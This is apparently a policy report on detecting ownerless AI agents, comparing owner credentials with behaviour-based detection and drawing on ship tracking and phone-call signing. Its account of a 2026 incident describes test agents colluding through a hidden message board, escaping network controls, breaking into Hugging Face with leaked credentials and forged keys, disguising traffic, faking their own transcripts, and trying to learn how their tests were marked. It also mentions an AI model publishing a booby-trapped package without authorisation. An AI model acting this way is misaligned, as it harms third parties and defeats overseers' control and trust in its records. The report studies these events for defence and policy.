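Broughel, in *operation chokepoint for ai agents*, replies that every regulation has this weakness. Know-your-customer rules have not eliminated fake identities or shell companies, but nobody treats that as a reason to abandon them. Broughel would judge a rule by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. This is a reasonable defence of registration in general, but it is weaker for a method meant to find a small number of dangerous agents, because the few it misses may be the ones that matter most.

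The concession is less damaging to the case for finding abandoned agents. Many of these, like the furniture shop's bookkeeping agent, operate lawfully, and few would plan to evade a check. An agent at the end of a long chain of delegation may be just as harmless. Rajagopalan is right about both. Even a few complying providers would help, since each is another place where a lapsed or missing credential could be noticed.

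For an agent released to earn its own living, the cost of operating without a binding could decide whether it survives. Suppose it earns $10 a day, and a server costs $6 a day from a host that checks bindings and $12 from one that doesn't. The agent could afford the first host but would go broke using the second.

However, the price probably wouldn't rise steadily as more providers complied. A hundred such agents need few servers, and two or three careless hosts competing for their business could supply them all at close to the normal price. The price would rise sharply only if careless hosts became scarce or the agents became numerous enough to compete for those hosts' servers. Cowen and Pearson make the related point that checks on computing power work as long as a few large firms own most of it, and that small providers, some of them abroad, make the checks less secure.

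Cowen and Pearson are largely right about escaped agents that take over other people's machines, because such agents buy nothing from the providers that would check them. They are also largely right about criminal groups, which can run agents on their own hardware or pay people to lend their names. Broughel likewise expects fully untethered agents to be mostly out of reach of rules that depend on lawful infrastructure.

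If providers complied widely, a borrowed name would become more valuable. More ownerless agents would then probably have valid bindings, and investigators would have to rely more on information from the people named in the bindings.

### Why a named front still helps

A valid binding can help investigators even when the person it names isn't responsible for the agent. Suppose a translation agent with a valid binding begins defrauding its customers, and the binding leads to a student who took £200 to register the agent. She can't stop it or repay anyone, but she can tell investigators who approached her and give them the messages and payment details. The issuer finds eleven more agents registered with her phone number and cancels all twelve credentials, so the agents now fail checks they should never have passed.

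Rajagopalan notes in an abstract in Marginal Revolution that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". The student is a poor officeholder, but the binding gives investigators a person to locate and question, which they would not have if the agent had no binding.

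Courts can also punish named people in large numbers. In the first quarter of 2026, British courts convicted 360 company directors of filing offences, and 23 directors received bans totalling 70 years (Young, 2026, *360 directors convicted of filing offences in three months, Companies House says*). Similar penalties for lending a name to an agent would make people more reluctant to do it, or at least lead them to charge more.

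It is harder to decide how much the student should have to know to be guilty. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) concludes that when an AI agent hires people to carry out parts of a crime, their liability probably depends on what they knew. Under the innocent agent principle, a person who unknowingly helps with somebody else's crime lacks the intent required for guilt. But Krook would impose strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, where the risk was common knowledge.

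Strict liability would probably discourage people from lending their names, but it would also give the student a reason to say nothing. Until somebody investigates, a victim of identity theft also looks much like someone who was paid to lend their name. It would be sensible to suspend the credential immediately, since a genuine owner can have it restored, and to hear the person's explanation before deciding whether to prosecute.

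## What missing identifiers revealed about ships and phone calls

Two older systems offer evidence on whether a missing identifier exposes people who want to stay hidden. Ships have broadcast their identities for about two decades, and American phone companies have signed calls for about five years. In both systems, many honest users lack the identifier and some of the worst offenders have one.

### Ships that do not broadcast

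The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is radio equipment, originally intended for safety at sea, that continuously broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed. Other ships, coastal stations and some satellites pick up the signals, and several websites show them on public maps. The crew can switch the equipment off, and may have a legitimate reason to, such as nearby pirates. Choudhury points out in *One Ship and Three Identities* that the ship reports all this information itself and nobody verifies it at the source. An AIS broadcast is therefore more like an agent stating its own name than one presenting a signed credential.

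A ship that stops broadcasting disappears from the AIS record, so counting silent ships requires another source of data. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) used radar satellites, which can detect large vessels at night and through cloud, whether or not they are broadcasting. Their images from 2017 to 2021 covered a little over 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, where more than 75% of industrial activity takes place.

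A program searched each image for spots much brighter than the water around them, and a neural network discarded false detections and estimated each vessel's length. The researchers then used 53 billion AIS positions to work out where every broadcasting ship probably was when the satellite passed over. They counted a detected vessel as not publicly tracked if it matched none of these ships. Another network used each vessel's length and surroundings, such as the water depth and the distance to port, to predict whether it was fishing, and was right about 90% of the time.

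On average, the radar detected about 63,300 vessels at any moment, and nearly half were fishing vessels. Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels, such as cargo ships and tankers. False detections made up at most about 2% of the data. The radar missed most vessels shorter than 15 metres, which are less likely to carry AIS, so the true untracked share is probably higher.

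Many of these vessels were not required to broadcast, because the rules vary by country, vessel size and activity. Others may have been broadcasting where satellites receive AIS poorly. Paolo and colleagues think poor reception could explain many of the untracked cargo ships and tankers in Asia.

A fishing vessel's silence is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing. The largest known cases of illegal fishing and forced labour involved fleets that mostly did not use AIS. But even if every illegal fishing vessel were silent, silence would be only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as common among them as in the whole industrial fishing fleet.

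A vessel's silence is more informative where most vessels broadcast. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) found that silent vessels accounted for about 35% of longline fishing north of Madagascar, but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. If every illegal vessel were silent, silence would be about three times as common among illegal vessels as among all vessels in the first area, and about ten times as common in the second.

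A silent vessel's location could also make it suspicious. From 2017 to 2019, the waters west of the Korean Peninsula had the highest density of fishing vessels in the world, but public tracking had not shown this. The number of vessels there peaked each May, when China bans fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. Paolo and colleagues also found an average of more than five untracked fishing vessels a week in the Galápagos Marine Reserve and more than 20 in the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park. In these cases the main clue was the vessel's location, which came from radar. The missing broadcast mostly meant that nobody could look up whose vessel it was.

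### Tankers under false flags

A ship's flag is closer than AIS to an owner binding because an authority issues it. The country that registers a ship takes on a duty to control it, and in return other countries generally may not interfere with the ship on the high seas. A ship sails under a false flag if it claims to be registered in a country that never registered it.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, had identified 587 ships flying false flags by late November 2026, nearly 11% more than in April (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Fraudsters set up websites for fake registries and issue forged certificates. Some ships have claimed the flags of countries that run no international register.

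According to the IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*, the agency's database marks a ship as falsely flagged after the country where it claims to be registered confirms that it is not legally registered there. The equivalent for an AI agent is a credential that proves invalid when checked with its supposed issuer, rather than a missing credential.

A false flag is a strong sign that something is wrong. Windward, a maritime data company, found 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags in the first quarter of 2026, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*. Of these, 88% had links to Western sanctions. But Windward estimated that the shadow fleet, the ships that carry sanctioned cargo, had more than 2,100 vessels. Even if all 290 tankers belonged to it, checking for false flags would have found less than 14% of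 the fleet.

Governments often sanctioned a ship before it began using a false flag. Panama removed the tanker *Jin Hui* from its register after the European Union sanctioned the ship, which then began broadcasting a Syrian flag. Syria told the IMO that it had never registered the ship. The false flag gave Sweden a reason to board a tanker that governments were already watching.

Much of the rest of the shadow fleet has genuine registrations from countries that do little to control their ships. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’*, gives the example of Gabon, which let a company based in the United Arab Emirates run its register. By 2024 the shadow fleet had made Gabon's register the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. These ships pass a flag check, just as an agent with a credential from a lax issuer would pass a binding check.

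### What happened to the ships

A falsely flagged ship is legally stateless, and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho writes that any country may enforce its laws against such a ship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is less explicit. Article 110 lets a warship board a foreign ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect the ship has no nationality. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation.

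The article does not mention seizure. According to the National Maritime Foundation's *‘Statelessness’ and Maritime Law Enforcement in International Law*, the United States considers stateless ships subject to every country's jurisdiction, while some scholars would allow only enough control to ensure a ship is seaworthy and follows international rules.

Governments have responded very differently to ships they found had no valid flag. The first four cases below come from the National Maritime Foundation. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) reports the fifth, and gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) reports the last.

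| Ship | Who acted, and when | Problem with the flag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kiwala* | Estonia, spring 2025 | False Djibouti flag | Detained |
| *Jaguar* | Estonia, spring 2025 | Two countries had removed it from their registers | Refused orders; Estonia escorted it away after a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace |
| *Boracay*, formerly *Kiwala* | France, autumn 2025 | No evidence for its claimed Benin flag | Detained; a court later convicted the captain in his absence |
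| *Jin Hui* | Sweden, May 2026 | False Syrian flag | Detained; police arrested the captain |
| *Midag* | EU forces, November 2026 | False flag | Allowed to sail on |
| *Soufia 1* | EU forces, December 2026 | No valid flag | Allowed to sail on |

The *Soufia 1* is the clearest example of a ship that was found to be stateless but not seized. EU forces gathered intelligence from maritime authorities and industry, then sent a boarding team from a Spanish frigate with helicopter support. The team photographed the tanker's registration papers and confirmed that it was stateless. EU forces let it go because Article 110 did not automatically allow them to seize it for breaking sanctions. The information they gathered may still support further sanctions or action at the ship's next port.

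Holding a ship is also expensive and awkward. British forces seized the tanker *Smyrtos* in June 2026, and in early December it was still anchored off southern England with more than 113,000 tonnes of oil on board, as Schuler reports in *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (2026).

The *Kiwala* was sailing again within months under a new name and another doubtful flag. Investigators could still identify it because a large merchant ship keeps one IMO number for life and must display it on the hull. Choudhury traces this rule to frauds like that of the *Salem* in the 1980s, a ship that used three names before its operators deliberately sank it. Operators can still evade the rule, and some have taken over the identities of scrapped ships. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Urges Member States to Crack Down on False-Flag Ships* (2026) reports that the head of the IMO complained in November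 2026 of ships hiding their numbers in the Strait of Hormuz.

A gap in a ship's AIS signal is weaker grounds for action than a false flag. US authorities said that the tanker *Marinera* had switched off its AIS at least 17 times near Iran. By the time they seized it in January 2026, it had switched from a false Guyanese flag to a Russian one, which Russia publicly confirmed. Lawyers still dispute whether the seizure was legal. Choudhury argues that irregular AIS data cannot by itself prove a ship stateless, because a properly registered ship can also send false signals or none.

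### Signed phone calls

Fraudsters can "spoof" a call by making a false number, such as a bank's, appear on the recipient's phone. The United States uses a system called STIR/SHAKEN to discourage this. The phone company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digital signature, its own name, the caller's number and a grade for how much it knows about the caller. The recipient's phone company then checks the signature, much as the parts supplier checked the bakery agent's credential.

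The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, proposed tighter rules in May 2026. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes three grades, known as attestation levels:

- **A (full):** the company put the call onto the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- **B (partial):** the company put the call onto the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number.
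- **C (gateway):** the company has no relationship with the caller, for instance because the call came from abroad, or it can't meet the conditions for the other levels.

The signature identifies the phone company, not the caller. In this respect it resembles the signature OpenAI puts on its ChatGPT agent's web requests.

Only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026, although that was the highest share recorded in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-authentication software and takes its figures from its customers, so the national share may differ. A phone company that blocked every unsigned call would block about 45% of all calls. Many of those would be legitimate, because the system works only on internet-based networks and a call can lose its signature when it passes through older equipment. TNS (2025), another company in this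 business, found that 86% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2024, while the signed share between smaller carriers fell by nearly 25%.

A phone company can learn a little more from the attestation level. In TransNexus's August data, robocalls (automated calls, usually with a recorded message) made up 1.6% of A-level calls, 3.8% of B-level calls and 7.8% of C-level calls. C-level calls were almost five times as likely as A-level calls to be robocalls, but about 92% of them were not. Convo, which provides video relay calls for Deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might get C-level attestations and that phone companies might then block them.

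Many illegal calls have high attestation levels. The FCC cites a filing in which the company Numeracle said that 48% of illegal calls had A-level attestations. It also cites the American Bankers Association, which examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had A-level or B-level attestations. TransNexus's data imply a lower share than Numeracle's, since its A-level calls were half as likely as calls overall to be robocalls. But Numeracle counted illegal calls, while TransNexus counted robocalls, some of which are legal. The bankers' figure is still hard to dismiss, because a spoofed call should never get an A-level attestation.

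Some phone companies sign calls dishonestly, and the FCC thinks unclear rules lead others to sign them incorrectly. A customer may get a number from one company and place calls through another, or buy service from a reseller several steps removed from the company that signs. The signing company then has to rely on what others tell it. Lingo Telecom accepted its customer's assurance about the numbers and gave A-level attestations to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that carried a fake recording of President Biden's voice.

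Investigators can use even a wrong signature to find out which company vouched for the call, so the system helps them trace calls even when it fails to identify bad ones. The FCC also applies a stricter rule to phone companies than to calls. A company may accept calls only from companies listed in a national database, which includes their plans for preventing illegal robocalls. Refusing those that aren't registered is more practical with phone companies than with callers, because there are far fewer companies and each has a strong commercial reason to register. Dishonest companies can register too, so the FCC wants phone companies to more thoroughly vet the companies whose calls they carry.

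### How far the comparison applies to agents

A missing identifier was informative when investigators could detect the ship or call anyway and nearly everything similar had the identifier. It was useful only if somebody could board the ship or block the call. These conditions rarely occurred together. Off Bangladesh, radar detected the fishing vessels, but almost none of them broadcast an identifier, so its absence gave no reason to suspect any particular vessel. A phone company can block any call it handles, but too many legitimate calls arrive unsigned for it to block every unsigned call. The EU could find and board the tanker *Soufia 1* but didn't have clear authority to keep it.

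Agents lack several features that made ships traceable. A tanker is one very large object that costs millions of dollars to replace. Detaining the *Kiwala* at least took that ship out of service for a while, whereas seizing a server might stop only one copy of an agent. Software that anyone can copy or alter also has no obvious equivalent of a permanent hull number.

Satellites cannot locate an AI agent. It runs on physical machines, and a large data centre is easy to photograph from space, but the photograph cannot show which of the thousands of programs inside has no owner. Ships also have crews. The *Soufia 1* had no valid flag, but it had 24 people on board, including a captain who cooperated with the inspection. An ownerless agent has no crew to show papers, answer questions or stand trial.

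Phone calls probably resemble AI agents more than ships do, because they are also cheap to make in large numbers and reach their targets through other companies' networks. This is discouraging, since coverage for calls is still only about 55% after five years of legal pressure. Coverage might be better for agents, because their credentials would travel over the internet instead of through old telephone equipment. But an issuer paid by its customers would be tempted, much as a careless phone company is, to vouch for people it had not checked.

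## Detecting ownerless agents by their behaviour

Behaviour-based detection lets a host, bank or website look for AI agents by how they buy servers, move money or send traffic. It doesn't require anyone to register first, just as radar could find a fishing vessel whether or not it broadcast its identity. It can also pick out an agent that uses a stolen or borrowed binding. Its main limit is that behaviour alone doesn't show whether an agent has an owner. An agent with an owner and one without can place identical orders at identical times, so an observer who notices something automated or harmful still has to find out whose it is.

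### What each observer can measure

A cloud firm sees which servers a customer rents, how the customer pays, and how much data moves between the servers. An agent that copied itself would rent a server with graphics processors, transfer many gigabytes of weights to it, and start a program there that might later rent another server. A company that serves an open-weight model to its own customers does the same whenever demand rises.

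OpenAI's monitoring of its own research machines gives some idea of how well a host can detect such agents by their behaviour. In the weeks around the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's tools raised alarms about a scan of the internal network, a crashed server and an odd pattern of credential requests. Agents that had exceeded their limits caused all three, but only the third alarm led staff to shut the tests down. OpenAI does not report how many harmless events set off similar alarms, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

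Model providers have the fullest view, because they can read what each account sends to the model and what the model returns. After the incident, OpenAI tested its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments on records of the attack, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. These experiments measured only how well it detects a known attack, not how often it would flag harmless actions.

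Safety filters can also block legitimate users, as happened to the victim of the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to analyse the attacker's commands with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. An attacker could do the same, and no model provider would see the activity.

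Even complete records can be hard to interpret. OpenAI gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work, including their written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe using another model to search the transcripts for agents that had faked parts of their own record. The search found 96, or about 7%, but missed several cases the investigators already knew about. A search for agents that had shown an interest in tampering found that at least 20% had done so under a strict definition and about 50% under a looser one. The investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days. A bank or cloud firm would have far less information about each agent and could not spend that much investigating it.

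Payment firms see amounts, times and who pays whom. An agent that supported itself would spend much of its income on servers and access to models, and nothing on wages or office rent. A one-person software business might have very similar accounts. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to rely on cryptocurrency, because banks ask for a human identity. Investigators can follow payments on a public blockchain, but the record contains wallet addresses instead of names. Nobody can disable such a wallet at the protocol level, so finding it would not freeze the money. The July incident did not test payment monitoring, since the agents ran on OpenAI's machines and used other people's leaked accounts.

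Websites can measure pointer movements, typing and the timing of requests. Wang and colleagues' classifier was less reliable on an unfamiliar task, and it was designed only to identify the visitor, not to determine whether the visitor had an owner. A website may also have data on too little of an agent's activity. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the July agents passed their commands through public datasets, text-sharing sites and more than a hundred single-use addresses on one public service. These sites all had good reputations, so traffic to them looked ordinary.

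Researchers can also set up a decoy, such as a server or password with no legitimate use, and examine whoever uses it. A decoy server can contain a hidden instruction that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack script would ignore. The July agents would probably have used a decoy password, since on 10 July they collected 14 working Hugging Face credentials from a public dataset and tested them. If Hugging Face had planted a decoy among them, it could have been alerted the day before the break-in. OpenAI says it is now adding tripwires of this kind.

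A decoy should cause some false alarms, but few. Furze's *Rogue AI* recounts an Anthropic test in which Claude, without authorisation, published a booby-trapped software package on the open internet. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs packages to check them for malware. A scanner like that would also set off decoys. The larger weakness is that decoys attract only agents looking for something to break into or steal, so they would miss the furniture shop's abandoned bookkeeping agent.

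### Why behaviour does not reveal ownership

Three signs come closest to showing that an agent has no owner: it pays its own bills, it copies itself, or nobody answers when a host tries to contact its owner. Each sign also appears in some owned agents and is missing from some ownerless ones.

| Sign | An owned agent that shows it | An ownerless agent that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pays its own bills | A trading agent that covers its server costs from its profits | An abandoned agent on a prepaid server |
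| Copies itself | A shop's customer-service agent that starts extra copies during a sale | An agent that stays on one rented machine |
| Nobody answers | A hobbyist's agent while the hobbyist is on holiday | An agent that replies from its dead owner's email account |

The third sign is the most useful because it directly tests whether somebody is reachable, but checking it takes time. A one-hour deadline for replies would wrongly flag agents whose owners were asleep, and a harmful agent could keep running throughout a month-long one. The agent must not be able to reply on the owner's behalf, so telephoning the owner is better than emailing, and asking for something only the owner can do is better still.

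Requiring all three signs together helps somewhat, because few ordinary agents earn enough to cover their own running costs, copy themselves between hosts and have an owner who ignores every message. But an agent that showed all three would already be close to self-sovereign, and a detector that required them all would miss most abandoned agents.

It is also difficult to measure how well any such detector works. To estimate the share of ownerless agents it catches, researchers need a reasonable number of agents they know to be ownerless. They cannot release some for a test, because they would then be the agents' owners. They could test whether a detector notices copying or unusual purchases, and then assume that ownerless agents would behave the same way.

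False alarms are easier to measure, but the trial has to be large. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 1%, researchers would need to run the detector on about 300 owned agents without any false alarms. Even a 1% rate can be too high when the target is rare. After the July incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and, as Furze reports, found three incidents in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. If each incident was a single run, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 1,400 harmless runs along with those three.

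### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case in which investigators had to use the behaviour of a group of AI agents to find out who was responsible for them.

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a program, then bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could download software packages from an internal server running Artifactory.

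Agents had been misusing that server since the spring. In May, during training, one agent needed a missing file and left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had also learned to make the server fetch pages from the internet for them. Their activity crashed the server on 4 July, and OpenAI wiped the messages when it rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found a new way to leave messages in folder names.

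Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and posted over 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the rest.

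On 9 July, agents got past OpenAI's network controls and took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left accessible without a login. They used it as a base for the rest of the attack. Early on 11 July, an agent used one of the leaked Hugging Face accounts to upload a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their own passwords. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on the servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part. Schneier (2026) quotes the company's finding, in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with such tests.

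Hugging Face concluded that the agents were after the test answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think the main purpose was to learn how the tests were marked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the marking program to check that they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. If Wijk and colleagues are right, Hugging Face misjudged the motive even though it had recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions.

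Both companies noticed parts of this activity, OpenAI as early as May.

| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
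| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged the crashed package server | Staff found that agents had taken it over, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous agent | OpenAI asked the next day whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual credential requests | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
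| 20 July | The two companies compared what they had found | They established that the agents were OpenAI's |

Hugging Face detected the attack by using language models to sort through its security alerts and connect related ones. Behaviour-based detection succeeded here, but late. According to noze, several of the company's security systems produced warnings during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. The agents had also disguised their traffic, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reconstructing the agents' encoding.

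Hugging Face announced that the attacker was an autonomous agent system that seemed to be built on a tool for security research. The company could not say which model the system used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. At that point, the evidence from the agents' behaviour was as consistent with an ownerless swarm as with one that had an owner.

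The owner was identified partly by chance. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI had found in an internal investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had found its agents using.

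Finding the agents' owner therefore took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face and a week from the end of the attack. Most of that time passed before OpenAI's alert on 19 July, after which the two companies needed only about a day. The alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, so if the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, the search might have taken much longer.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, "potentially outside intended scope", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But OpenAI made this claim after studying the attack closely, and the system may do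 worse on a new one.

The records may be unreliable too. The 96 faked transcripts contained only small tests, such as a command that returned a different word from the one it should have. Wijk and colleagues could see the agents setting up these fakes, but could not rule out larger ones that they had missed. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive, which is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts it gave the investigators. Monitoring frontier models is also getting harder as they become more capable, and researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

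### Whether a binding would have helped

OpenAI owned the agents throughout, so Hugging Face would have been wrong to take a missing binding as a sign that nobody owned them. By the time anyone was investigating, Hugging Face had seen the break-in, which was a much better reason for suspicion than a missing binding. It needed to know who owned the agents, and only a binding that was present could have shown that.

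If every request had carried OpenAI's credential, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI on 11 July and perhaps cut short an attack that lasted more than two days. But the agents would have had to keep presenting the credential while they were evading OpenAI's controls. They reached Hugging Face from the hijacked program on Modal's servers, where OpenAI could not have attached the credential to their traffic. A binding on the hijacked machine would have led to its innocent renter.

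Hugging Face would have gained more by asking for proof that the uploader held a private key. Anyone who copied the stolen credentials could use them, as with a password. If every automated upload had required a fresh signature from the account holder's agent, the 14 leaked credentials would have been useless without the matching keys. That might have stopped the first step of the break-in, but it would also have locked out every user who uploads data with an ordinary script and without a key.

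A signature is only as reliable as the protection of its signing key. The July agents found a signing key inside Hugging Face's systems and used it to issue themselves new passes, which the company's software accepted as genuine. They did the same to OpenAI's package server. An agent that broke into an issuer of owner bindings could presumably give itself any number of valid credentials in the names of real owners, until the issuer noticed and replaced the key.

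The incident supports the older case for bindings, that they help trace harm, more than the case for detecting ownerless agents. The attack was detected from the agents' behaviour, and their owner was traced through identifiers they happened to leave behind. SANS's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise describes OpenAI as supplying the part of the account that Hugging Face could not. A proper binding could have identified the owner sooner.

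Identifying an agent's owner quickly can matter a great deal. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. During the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and the discovery that the agents were OpenAI's, a government could have blamed the wrong country.

Other victims cannot expect an owner to come forward. In August, Furze reports, the security firm Dream found evidence of an autonomous attack on a government in the Asia-Pacific region. Up to eight agents took over 85 government accounts in four days and reached more than 2,500 personnel records. Somebody had assembled them from two freely available agent programs. A criminal who did this would have good reason to stay silent, and the victim could not easily tell the criminal's agents from agents that nobody controlled.

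### The two methods compared

| | Missing binding | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer sees | Whether the agent presents a valid credential | Purchases, payments or traffic, and for a model provider the agent's text |
| Who must cooperate | Nearly all owners, trusted issuers, and the counterparties that ask | One observer can start alone, but several may need to pool their evidence |
| Usual false alarms | Owners who never registered or forgot to renew | Busy lawful software, security researchers and unusual hobby projects |
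| Privacy cost | An issuer knows the owner's identity and may learn where the agent shops | Observers record and analyse the activity of everybody, including people |
| Speed | Under a second, once the agent reaches a counterparty that checks | From minutes to weeks |
| Ownerless agents missed | Those with stolen, borrowed or outdated bindings, and those that never meet a check | Quiet abandoned agents, and those that imitate ordinary customers |

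Behaviour-based detection has a large practical advantage in late 2026 because hardly any agents carry a binding. Hugging Face could look for strange activity on its own servers without waiting for a law or a standard. But detection becomes harder once an agent spreads its activity across several companies, because they need to cooperate. In July, Modal's customer, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence, but nobody combined it for a week.

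Pooling evidence earlier would reduce privacy. Hugging Face was glad to run its analysis on its own machines, partly because this kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. If cloud firms, banks and websites routinely combined their records to look for ownerless agents, they would also assemble detailed histories of ordinary people and businesses. A binding check can reveal much less about a customer, as long as the issuer does not record every purchase.

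The two methods also differ in what an observer can reasonably do after an alarm. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an experiment if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That is sensible for a company's own tests, where a mistaken pause loses some research time. A host that shut down a customer's server on the same evidence might take a clinic's booking system offline. Observers outside the company that runs the agent will more often respond to a behavioural alarm by asking about it than by shutting something down, and a host can use a binding to find out whom to ask.

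### Using both methods together

The methods tend to miss different agents, so combining them can help. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10 million agents were ownerless, and 90 of those 100 had no binding. Suppose a detector flags 80% of ownerless agents and 1% of owned ones. These rates are invented, and rather optimistic given how little anyone has measured.

At 95% coverage, about 500,000 owned agents lack a binding. The detector flags about 5,000 of them, along with 72 of the 90 unbound ownerless agents. An agent that fails both checks therefore has about a 1.4% chance (72 in 5,072) of being ownerless. At 99.99% coverage, about 1,000 owned agents lack a binding and the detector flags ten of them, so the chance rises to about 88% (72 in 82).

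| Evidence against an agent | Chance that it is ownerless, at 95% coverage | At 99.99% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious behaviour only | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Missing binding only | 0.018% | 8% |
| Both | 1.4% | 88% |
| Both, if the detector wrongly flags 10% of unregistered owned agents | 0.14% | 42% |

At 20 minutes per agent, one person could investigate all 82 flagged agents in about 27 hours, whereas investigating all the unbound agents would take nine weeks. At 95% coverage, investigating only the flagged agents cuts the work from more than 80 years to about ten months. So even fairly low coverage can be useful to an investigator with a good detector.

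The drawback is that more ownerless agents go undetected. The detector misses 18 of the 90 without a binding, and the ten with valid bindings pass the first check, so 28 of the 100 are missed. An investigator could also run the detector on agents with bindings, which would catch eight of those ten but, at 95% coverage, would also flag about 95,000 owned agents. Contacting the named owners of only the most suspicious agents would be more practical.

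The figures of 1.4% and 88% assume that the errors are independent, meaning that an owned agent without a binding is no more likely to set off the detector than an owned agent with one. This may well be false. Hobbyists, researchers and people who want privacy are the least likely to register, and their agents look least like the ordinary commercial agents that a company would probably train its detector on. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of owned agents without a binding instead of 1%, the chance that a flagged agent was ownerless would fall to 0.14% at 95% coverage and 42% at 99.99%.

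A detector that looks for copying might instead raise most of its false alarms among agents with bindings, because large companies register their agents and are the most likely to run fleets that copy themselves. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of the unregistered owned agents, the chance at 95% coverage would rise to about 13%. An investigator would need to measure the false alarm rate among unregistered agents, because an average over all agents could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

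The 80% detection rate may vary just as much. Suppose that 60 of the 90 unbound ownerless agents are abandoned and the other 30 have escaped or been released on purpose. A detector that looks for copying and break-ins might flag 24 of the escaped or released agents (80%) but only 6 of the abandoned ones (10%). At 99.99% coverage, a flagged agent would still have a 75% chance of being ownerless, so the method would seem to work well despite missing two-thirds of the 90. For abandoned agents, a lapsed binding is probably better evidence of ownerlessness than anything they do.

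## How ownerless agents earn money and buy computing power

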